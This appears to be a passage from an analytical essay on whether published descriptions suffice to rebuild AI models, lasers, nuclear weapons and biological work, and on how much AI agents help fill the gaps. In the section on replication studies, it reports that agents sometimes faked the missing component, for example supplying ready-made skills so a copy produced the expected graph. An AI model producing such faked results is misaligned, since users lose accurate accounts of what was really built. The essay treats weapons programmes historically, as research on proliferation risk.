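3. Have it try each problem 16 times, and reward correct answers in the right format.
4. Adjust the model so that attempts that scored above the group's average become more likely.

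DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of human reasoning to imitate. The model's score on a difficult American maths exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and it began to write longer answers and check its own work. Further training made the final version, R1, more useful for general tasks and its answers easier to read.

R1 scored 79.8% on that exam, above the 74.4% OpenAI had reported for o1, but 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, below o1's 77.3%. Each company tested its own model, so small differences mean little. By then OpenAI had also announced a stronger successor, o3. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but a model can match another's exam results without being as useful.

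DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reasoning training at about $294,000. That excludes the base model, which had cost about $5.6 million to train, and neither figure includes failed experiments or staff. The simple method would not have produced R1 without a strong base model.

It is unclear how much the o1 announcement helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published its version of reinforcement learning for maths early in 2024, months before o1, so it was already working on the problem. OpenAI's graphs probably made DeepSeek more confident that a much larger training run would be worthwhile.

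### Attempts that failed or stayed private

Most of these rebuilders were specialists with a large budget or a sponsor, and they mostly needed computing power, clean data and engineering more than the text the makers had left out. But the table includes only successes. If people tried to rebuild ten systems, matched five in six months and gave up on the others, the table would show five copies and a typical time of six months.

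Cottier found only one other group that had explicitly set out to replicate GPT-3, the volunteer collective EleutherAI. It had not succeeded by the time of his study, though it had trained a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

Connor Leahy, who later helped found EleutherAI, made his own version of GPT-2 as a student in Munich. He planned to publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum*, he admits that he didn't have all the details of OpenAI's method and had made "several rookie mistakes" in testing the model, such as letting training data into the test. In his technical account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he complains at length about confusing documentation and error messages in Google's software. Another enthusiast "almost" replicated the smallest GPT-2 on donated equipment and described the work in a blog series that began with *Part 1* (2020). After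 an eighth of the training, that copy was noticeably worse than OpenAI's at predicting text.

People rarely report so frankly that they fell short, and companies have even less reason to. Unpublished successes distort the table in the other direction. The groups that told OpenAI about their copies of GPT-2 had finished before the Brown students published theirs, so six months overstates how long the first replication took.

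### Help from the original designer

As in *In re Brown*, a successful copy does not show that a description was sufficient if the builders got other help from the designer. AI developers can get such help without meeting the designer.

One way to rebuild a system is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on worked answers from its own R1 project, and they became much better at reasoning. Anyone who buys access to a model can therefore use its answers to train a rival, which helps explain why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning.

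In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it did not publish that evidence. *DeepSeek-R1* says that DeepSeek trained its base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text from other models. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. So even by DeepSeek's account, R1 was not a completely independent rebuild. The reasoning method looks more independent than the base model, because most of R1-Zero's improvement came during DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning, and o1's full reasoning was mostly hidden.

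Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, such as which experiments failed, even if their employer forbids them to take documents. Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, left OpenAI with several colleagues and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic trained a large language model that year, but this doesn't show what strangers could do with the GPT-3 paper, since some of the model's builders had written the paper. In 2025 Meta hired several researchers who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Outsiders can see such moves, but they can't measure how much time the newcomers' experience saves.

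Others can sometimes get a withheld system without rebuilding it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on the company's computers, and that somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. A developer estimating how long a secret will last therefore has to consider the fastest way others could get the system, which may be much faster than rebuilding it.

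### How far behind open models are in late 2026

The leading American companies now say much less about their best models than OpenAI said about GPT-3. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method. Since then, announcements of the strongest closed models have mostly covered test scores, prices and safety assessments.

Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights and often a paper on the method. People can run and modify these open-weight models, but the releases leave out some of what is needed to train one from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. A few projects publish everything. For example, a Swiss public consortium released its model's weights, data and training code.

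Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the date each major open-weight model's weights came out with the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Several flagship models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at release. The best open-weight model in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

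Other measurements of general ability give similar results. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used an index that combines many tests and found that the average gap had grown slightly, from three months in their organisation's October 2025 study to four. Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months from the length of the software tasks that models can complete.

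The gap seems to be wider for hacking, where a delay matters more. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. Earlier open models had trailed by six to ten. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based that estimate on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The studies used different tests, so they do not show whether the gap has widened since the summer.

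Cloutier and colleagues warn against comparing models from different years on a single set of tests, because every test reflects what people cared about when they wrote it. A matching score also doesn't mean the open-weight developers have worked out a rival's design, since they may have found another method or trained on the rival's answers. How they matched the score doesn't matter to somebody who only wants to use the ability.

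All these lags start from the day a closed model became public, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses they disclosed in December. An open-weight model three months behind the best public models is therefore further behind those unreleased ones.

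## When has a full written description not been enough?

Outsiders rebuilt GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3 largely from what their makers had published, but people building physical things have sometimes failed with far more information. These failures are the strongest evidence against premise 2 of the capable-implementer argument, that anyone able to use a published part can find the rest in public sources. Some of what a builder needs may never have been written down.

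### A laser that nobody built from papers alone

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at a much higher pressure than anyone else had managed. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built one could assemble the simplest version in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) traced how other laboratories learned to make it. He found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one in the summer of 1971. He interviewed their staff in depth, and later the staff of five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread to Britain.

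Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, some with unpublished reports. Apart from the inventors, every laboratory that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser. Staff from the learning laboratory visited or telephoned the other, and often had to do so again after a first attempt failed. In four of the twelve transfers that Collins mapped, somebody went to work at the other laboratory for a time. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

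In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of what people missed. A circuit diagram showed a large capacitor connected to the laser's top electrode. Anyone working from the diagram would naturally put this heavy object on the bench, but the connecting wire was then too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a successful laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built one too.

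Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One group tried this and found it impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both sets of electrodes worked well.

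However, the published descriptions were far from complete, and some authors had left things out deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. Collins said in 2021 that the journals had contained very good information, which is hard to reconcile with his original judgement that the early articles did little more than claim priority. There is better evidence that more detail would not always have helped. A British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy did not work, and the group gave up without finding out why.

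Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more complicated version. The groups most likely to build the laser without a visit were therefore those that might have invented it themselves.

### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins later studied a case in which the important details had been in print for years. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists planning new gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. A group at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 400 million in sapphire for about 20 years. Researchers at several Western universities tried to repeat the measurement, but until the summer of 1999 none had measured a Q above about 50 million.

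*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a team at Glasgow University finally measured a high Q in sapphire. Its members spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The team then tried twenty ways of hanging a crystal the Russian had left behind, before he discovered from his notebooks that this piece was not very good. He returned with another, and in June 1999, after a further week's work, they measured a Q of over 100 million.

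The crystal hangs from a thread, and friction between them drains energy from the vibration. In a book published in English in 1985, the Moscow group said that a film of fat where they touch was important, and even suggested pork fat. The book also had a diagram with a very short thread, which a reader could easily take for a simplified drawing. But readers could not learn from the book how much grease to use. The Russian visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear, and the Glasgow physicists found that this worked for only some of them. They also learned patience from him, because he would keep making tiny adjustments for days when they would have accepted the result after a morning of similar readings.

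Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on through personal contact:

1. **Concealed knowledge** consists of tricks that experts keep to themselves or journals have no room for.
2. **Mismatched salience** means that the expert does not realise what the newcomer needs to hear, and the newcomer does not know what to ask.
3. **Ostensive knowledge** is easy to show but hard to describe, such as the right amount of grease.
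4. **Unrecognised knowledge** covers things experts do without realising that they matter.
5. **Uncognizable knowledge** covers abilities that people pick up only by imitation, such as speaking their native language grammatically.

These kinds of knowledge protect a design to very different degrees, and knowledge called "tacit" has often just not been written down yet. An author could supply the first kind by writing more, answering a few questions by email might supply much of the second, and a film could show some of the third. The fourth disappears when scientists understand the process better. Only the fifth might be impossible ever to write down, and Collins did not think it had played a part in the sapphire case.

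Lack of the skill also held people up for less than the full 20 years. Western groups were trying for only part of that time, and Collins attributes only part of the delay to tacit knowledge. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian result independently.

The visits also persuaded the Glasgow team that the Russian result was genuine and that the measurement was extremely difficult, so the team kept trying through months of failure. Collins suggests that scientists should routinely report how many attempts a result took. That would help honest readers, but somebody copying a dangerous design could also use it to judge how long to persevere.

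### What weapons designers could not write down

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons also depend on tacit knowledge. Their study, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, draws on interviews with more than forty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore.

The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but did not fully trust them. One thought that the programs explained 95% of the physics at best, and sometimes only half. Experienced designers judged which results to believe, a skill they learned by working beside older colleagues and seeing how tests turned out. Even with a suitable background in physics, a newcomer took about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. Factory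 workers also had to learn how to fill gaps in the specifications, which were never quite complete.

Some of the designers had reason to stress their own judgement, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that neither the laboratory staff who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists denied the role of tacit knowledge. A more serious limitation is that most interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons with little margin for error. Their experience may be less relevant to the simpler weapons that a new nuclear state would build.

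For those, the two sociologists turned to the history of national programmes.

| Programme and starting date | Written help from an earlier programme | Contact with earlier designers | Years to first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1942 | None | None | 3 |
| Soviet Union, 1945 | Detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs | None in the design team | 4 |
| Britain, 1947 | Manual compiled from memory | More than twenty scientists had worked at Los Alamos | 5 |
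| France, 1955 | None known | None known | 5 |
| China, about 1955 | Papers that Soviet advisers left behind | Very little | About 9 |

The Soviet case comes closest to a test of a full written description. Fuchs had worked on the American bomb, and Soviet scientists set out to copy it from his account. The stolen material gave them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once and spared them blind alleys, as Judge Warren feared Morland's article would. But according to their leader, Yuli Khariton, they still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. He asked for 70 people at the start and eventually needed many times that number.

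Britain had veterans of Los Alamos as well as written documents, and its scientists hoped to avoid repeating the work done there. A 1944 plan allowed for fewer than 400 staff for all atomic research. By 1952 the programme had over 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them were working on weapons. The British veterans had not, between them, worked on every part of the project, and they could know what a component should be like without knowing how to make it.

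American officials have said that China later gave Pakistan a complete, tested design but Pakistan still needed several years to master part of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite one official who reportedly compared the design to a recipe, which does not guarantee a good cake at the first attempt. This evidence is weaker because it comes from officials' statements about a secret programme.

These programmes also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, so we can't tell from their length how long the design work alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against deriving any figure in months or years from them. There is also good evidence against relying on tacit knowledge for protection, because a state with enough scientists, money and determination can recreate the missing skill. The Soviet Union, France and China all succeeded without extensive help from experienced designers,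 and the first test in each country seems to have worked.

The Nth Country Experiment is compatible with this history, because its three physicists only had to complete a design on paper.

### Knowledge that nobody passes on

If some knowledge exists only in people, a country can lose it. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that if designers died without training successors, anyone who wanted the bomb again would have to go through something like the original invention. That would not make disarmament permanent, because later builders would know that a bomb was possible and the civil nuclear industry would have preserved some of the relevant skills. But relearning the rest would take time, during which other countries might notice. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) includes the erosion of tacit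 knowledge among the steps that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 submarine warhead, and dismantled the plant. In 2000 it needed more to refurbish old warheads, but GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) concluded that the responsible agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), no longer knew how to make it. NNSA had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost all the expert staff had retired or left. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million.

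In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied having forgotten the recipe but acknowledged that losing experienced staff had complicated the work.

The production problem is more revealing than the argument over the recipe. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites a Los Alamos journal's account of how staff reconstructed the process from historical records. The new material was purer than the old and lacked an impurity the warhead needed, so staff had to change the process to put it back. This resembles Collins's unrecognised knowledge, since the reconstructed process did not reproduce an important feature of the old product.

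Tacit knowledge accounts for only part of the delay. GAO also blamed poor management, because the new plant opened about a year late and the agency had made too little use of a pilot plant. Critics of new weapons thought that supporters of those weapons exaggerated the loss of knowledge. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* says that Fogbank had served as an argument for designing replacement warheads, when the agency had only needed to give production some priority.

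Fogbank is also poor evidence about whether a complete description is enough, because the records were thin. Better records might have helped a good deal. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says that staff at Rocky Flats, a closed weapons plant, documented every process in detail, and that those records still help Los Alamos staff make better decisions. The Los Alamos staff are experts, though, and can ask colleagues about anything the documents leave unclear.

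### Biological weapons programmes

Tacit knowledge can be expected to matter in biology, because living material varies and it is often unclear why an experiment failed. Two scholars of weapons proliferation have examined how much it mattered in practice.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared state programmes with that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She found that an organisation's ability to bring different specialists together and let them learn from one another mattered more than its collection of documents. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, but when it moved production to a new site, written procedures were not enough, and experienced staff had to help the newcomers for several years. Secrecy made this harder by separating people who needed each other's knowledge. Iraq's programme started with fewer skilled people and achieved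 much less.

Aum had money and scientifically trained members, and the police left it largely alone for several years, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this failure largely to how the cult was run. Its leaders valued loyalty over competence and demanded quick results, which left little room for the patient teamwork that difficult laboratory work requires. The cult's chemical weapons were crude too, but its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Poor organisation can therefore keep a group from succeeding with one kind of weapon without preventing it from committing mass murder with another.

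Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), looked at published experiments that commentators had treated as recipes for terrorists. She interviewed the scientists and found that their work depended on skills that particular laboratories had built up over years. Even new members of those laboratories could struggle with procedures their colleagues considered routine.

Together, these studies are strong evidence that a published method does not make every reader a competent practitioner. They are weaker evidence about what the best-organised group could do. Few programmes are known, and Aum was managed so badly that a future group could easily do better. Outsiders might not know about a programme that worked and stayed secret. The known programmes also predate much of the equipment and commercial help now available to ordinary biologists.

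### Relearning the skill, or buying it

In most of these cases, the first people to acquire the tacit knowledge had no teacher. They learned by trial and error, and other people can do the same. How long that takes depends largely on what each attempt requires and how much people learn from a failure. Someone debugging a program usually gets an error message, while the British group whose laser didn't work had no idea what to change next.

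Newcomers may also be able to buy what they lack the skill to make or do themselves. Within a few years of the first announcement, two Canadian firms were making TEA lasers. One British laboratory that had failed to build its own bought a laser instead, and so did not need to know where to put the capacitor. In biology, kits replace some procedures that researchers once had to master, videos demonstrate others, and contract laboratories carry out work for customers. As these products and services spread, a description that most readers could not use when it appeared can become usable.

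Iraq's nuclear programme collected the relevant literature, bought a great deal of specialised equipment abroad and had ample computing power, but it still had no bomb when it ended in 1991 after some fifteen years. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had set it back badly, and MacKenzie and Spinardi also point to a shortage of skilled people, whom Iraq could not simply buy as it did equipment. Buying equipment also exposes the buyer, and foreign governments intercepted some of Iraq's orders. Contract laboratories have a similar chance to question a suspicious customer, if they check.

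Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey challenge this view more directly in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), arguing that safety assessments exaggerate the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. They think that much of what people call tacit can be put into words, and that scientists have already documented many laboratory procedures in enough detail to guide others. They also cite people who accomplished difficult technical tasks without formal training, including the Norwegian extremist who made explosives for his 2011 attack.

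Their first point fits Collins's own classification, in which most tacit knowledge is open to better explanation, and it is a strong objection to treating the barrier as permanent. The Norwegian case is weaker support, because it shows only that one determined amateur succeeded at one task, not how many others tried and failed. Explosives are also a different problem from living organisms. Even a careful written account can omit a detail that its author doesn't know is important. The Fogbank staff had to discover for themselves that an impurity mattered.

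### What tacit knowledge protects, and for how long

Tacit knowledge protects software the least. Anyone can copy code exactly, and a program that works on one computer will usually work on another. GPT-3 required expensive computing and scarce engineers, yet outsiders matched it in under two years.

Missing skill can delay others from copying a laboratory device by months to several years. The delay is longest when attempts are slow and failures reveal little about what went wrong. It ends quickly if a group with a working device welcomes visitors or a company starts selling the device. Large weapons programmes have taken longer, but shortages of material and industrial capacity account for much of that time. A state that already has both should expect a shorter delay from missing skill alone.

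The difficulty of working from a written description is hardest to quantify in biology. The old programmes suggest that a large organisation would need years and a badly run small one would fail, but commercial services have since made some of the necessary skills easier to obtain. A publisher who relies on this difficulty as a barrier should name the step that readers will find hard and check whether anyone now sells it.

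Getting a published design to work can also depend on people who already have the skill. An article may have many readers, none of whom can make its design work until one hires somebody who has done it before.

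## How far do AI assistants widen the group that can build from a description?

AI systems can give a reader who gets stuck on a design some of the help that once required finding an expert. A language model can suggest a missing setting, write missing code or explain an error message. An AI agent, which is a language model that can operate a computer by itself, can do much of the building. If this help is good enough, people who could use a published design but not fill its gaps may now be able to fill them. The evidence for this is much stronger in software than in laboratory work.

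### How often an expert succeeded without AI

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, describes his attempts to rebuild the methods in 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code. He began them between 2012 and 2017, before language models could help. He reproduced 162 of the papers (63.5%), counting a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least three quarters of its claims. He rarely suspected that the other results were false, so the descriptions seem to have been the main problem.

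Raff reproduced clear papers most often. He measured clarity by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a nearly complete program, and he reproduced every paper that he needed to read only once. This measure is partly circular, since an easy method takes fewer readings. He also had more success with papers that listed their training settings and with those that had more tables, which gave him exact numbers to aim at. He had less success with papers that had more equations. The year of publication made no difference. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one.

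Raff also sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He succeeded in 22 of the 26 cases where an author replied, but in only one of the 24 where nobody did. He presumably wrote mostly when he was stuck, so this difference suggests that real gaps were hard to fill without the designer's help. A reply may also have encouraged him to keep going.

This is one person's experience, and some of the methods were common and also explained in lecture notes. His longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off.

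### PaperBench and its two versions

In April 2025 OpenAI released a similar test for AI agents. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, chose 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and tested agents in three stages:

1. The agent reads the paper and writes a program to reproduce its results. It may search the internet, but it may not open the authors' code or anyone else's replication.
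2. The researchers run the program on a fresh computer.
3. Another AI system grades the work against a checklist that one of the paper's authors helped to write. The 20 checklists contain 8,316 items, which cover whether the code looks right, whether it ran and whether the results match.

The best agent in the main test, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, the researchers compared OpenAI's o1 with people who had or were pursuing doctorates in machine learning. The best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6%. o1 was ahead at first but mostly stopped improving after an hour.

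Each agent also received an addendum in which the original authors clarified points in their paper. Raff's experience suggests this help was valuable. PaperBench therefore measures what an agent can do with a paper and some clarifications from its authors, not with the paper alone.

Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba (2026) launched on 3 August 2026, scored 93.0% on the Code-Dev version of PaperBench, according to the model's page from Qwen, Alibaba's model-building team. The page lists the result under PaperBench and identifies the version in a note. The result is more than four times as high as the score above, but Code-Dev is easier because the judge reads the code and nobody runs it.

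| Model | Score published | Version | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2025 | Full | o3-mini | 21.0% |
| o1 | April 2025 | Code-Dev | o3-mini | 43.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | August 2026 | Code-Dev | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | August 2026 | Code-Dev | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Code-Dev | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Code-Dev | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% |

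The closest earlier figure is o1's 43.4%, but it came from a different judge and agent program. The 2026 scores all used the same method, and the jump from Qwen3.7-Max to Qwen3.8-Max is large. Agents have clearly become much better at turning a paper into plausible code.

However, plausible code does not always reproduce the result, and o1's scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated. Newer models may also have been trained on some of the answers, because the original code for almost all of the papers is online. Starace and colleagues warned that this might become a problem.

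Qwen has published the weights of a text-only version of the model, so people with powerful enough computers can use it without going through a company that might refuse to help them.

### When the result has to match

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) required agents to run their programs and reproduce one particular number, within a set margin, from each of 100 papers from a 2025 conference. They grouped the papers by what each paper's authors had released.

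| What the authors released | What the agent still had to do | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model and run the experiment | 27% |
| Data only | Write the code, then do any training and run the experiment | 15% |

None of the four models in the study was among the strongest available, so the best current agents would probably do better. The success rate was almost two thirds lower without the authors' code, which suggests that withholding code still offers some protection. But the results with and without code come from different papers, and the papers without code may have been harder.

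Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, avoided this problem by deleting parts of working research programs and asking agents to replace them. This is probably the closest experiment to building from a partial design. The success rate fell rapidly as the researchers deleted more. Agents that could run and debug their code tended to do better, and agents were much more likely to succeed with five attempts than with one. Someone who can recognise a working copy can make as many attempts as their budget allows.

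Many failures in *RECLAIM* came from careless work rather than missing information. The agents' most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. On average, failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget.

Training can correct some of these habits. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) created 310 tasks by hiding results figures in published papers, and gave agents an hour to redo the experiment behind each figure. They used most of the tasks to train Faraday, a fairly small model that plans the work and delegates the programming to a much larger coding agent based on GPT-5.5.

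Faraday beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks. It had trained on those tasks, so its results on unfamiliar papers about AI for science are better evidence. It beat both models on 60% of those papers, and its average lead across all of them was modest, at 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5. An AI judge gave these scores, and its rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts, who also did not agree closely with one another.

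The other agents sometimes faked the missing part. One task was to build a system that learned skills by exploring and then used them on new problems, but Claude's best attempt gave the system ready-made skills. A copy like this may produce the right graph, but it is no use to someone who wants the real system.

All the agents did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data contains less about those papers and because newer experiments need more computing power. If so, AI may help most with designs that have been public for years.

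### Rebuilding an analysis from its methods text

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a written method is enough to rebuild a statistical analysis. The study used 48 economics and political science papers with published code that human checkers had already confirmed to work. Each AI agent received the original data, a description of the methods taken from the paper, and the paper's tables with the numbers removed. It did not see the code, the results or the paper itself.

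The three best agents got the direction of an effect right about 85–91% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing a positive effect. More than 80% of the best agent's estimates fell within the original study's margin of error. These figures exclude estimates that an agent failed to produce, about one in seven for the best agent. Exact results were much rarer, and even the best agents came close to reproducing all the numbers in only about a fifth of the papers.

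Gaps in the papers caused more of the discrepancies than the agents' mistakes did. For example, one paper did not say which number in its data stood for Democrats. One agent guessed 100 and got the analysis wrong, while another correctly guessed 200. An AI system judged the causes, and people who checked a sample of its judgements agreed with only two thirds of them.

An agent in this test could not check its guess because the researchers had hidden the results. Someone rebuilding a published system could usually try both numbers and compare the results with the published performance figures, so the test may understate how well agents fill this kind of gap. Because the agents started with the original data, the test may also overstate how well they handle other gaps.

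### Starting without the description

These experiments all involve completing a design. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to originating one. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days, $3,000 for using the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The unpublished papers' authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

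The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

The agent often came up with ideas like those in the finished papers, but rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. In both projects it abandoned its most ambitious goals within ten hours, and it finished with more than half its budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised its work, it added caveats instead of changing the research. A reader of the finished papers would have known which ideas were worth pursuing, and the agent already had the engineering skill to do much of the work.

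Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI system had done the work, and stronger models have come out since. AI systems are also much better at coming up with new designs when a computer can check each attempt, as in the ECDSA.Fail contest.

### Novices at the laboratory bench

A language model's knowledge of biology helps a beginner only if the beginner can apply it by hand. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether novices could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do, according to a researcher writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

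*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. Earlier hands-on studies were short or involved at most ten people. Hong's team recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have language models and the internet and 76 to have the internet alone.

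For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked independently on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use.

Four participants with language models (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. The difference was not significant.

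However, so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks and got further through almost every step. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but even this narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models lowered that chance, to 2.62.

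Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This fits the idea that some tacit knowledge is easier to show than to describe. But the researchers had also expected growing cells to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, and it was easier than they thought, even for people without a model.

Bad advice was another obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models were often wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model.

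The conditions also differed from those a real group would face. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project. But participants could not ask another person for help or study at home, and they had only eight weeks.

### Why code and bench work differ

Language models seem to help novices much more when the biology is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models did better than novices with only the internet, and better than experts. The samples were small. Ten people without scientific training did the written tasks, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did the computing tasks.

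Software also gives quicker and clearer feedback than a laboratory experiment. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) notes that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

Even the newest agents have trouble deciding what to do next in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real projects up to the point where the scientists had to choose another experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria reflected what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice. The agents interpreted earlier results well. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they already had much of the knowledge they needed, and a partial design may contain many such hints.

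The studies also tested different users. In the software experiments, the agent did all the work with tools that specialists had set up for it. In Hong's trial, a beginner had to ask the right question, notice a wrong answer and carry out the advice by hand. Experienced scientists may get more from the same model. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, for example, had GPT-5 work on making a common laboratory procedure more efficient over several rounds of experiments. But a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that scientists also get less help from AI in the laboratory, though they use it a great deal.

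Some of the contrast arises because the best software results come from models released in 2026, while Hong's participants used models from mid-2025.

### Who can fill the gaps now

Publishers who leave details out of a software design to protect it can no longer safely assume that only experts can work them out. An AI agent may find the missing part by trying many versions if that part is ordinary code or a few settings and a reader can easily tell whether the copy works. Agents are less reliable when they cannot check their guesses or when much of the program is missing.

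Even in software, AI assistants do not remove the need for computing power. Salunkhe and colleagues included only experiments that needed at most 96 hours on one high-end AI chip, so their results provide little evidence about systems as large as GPT-3.

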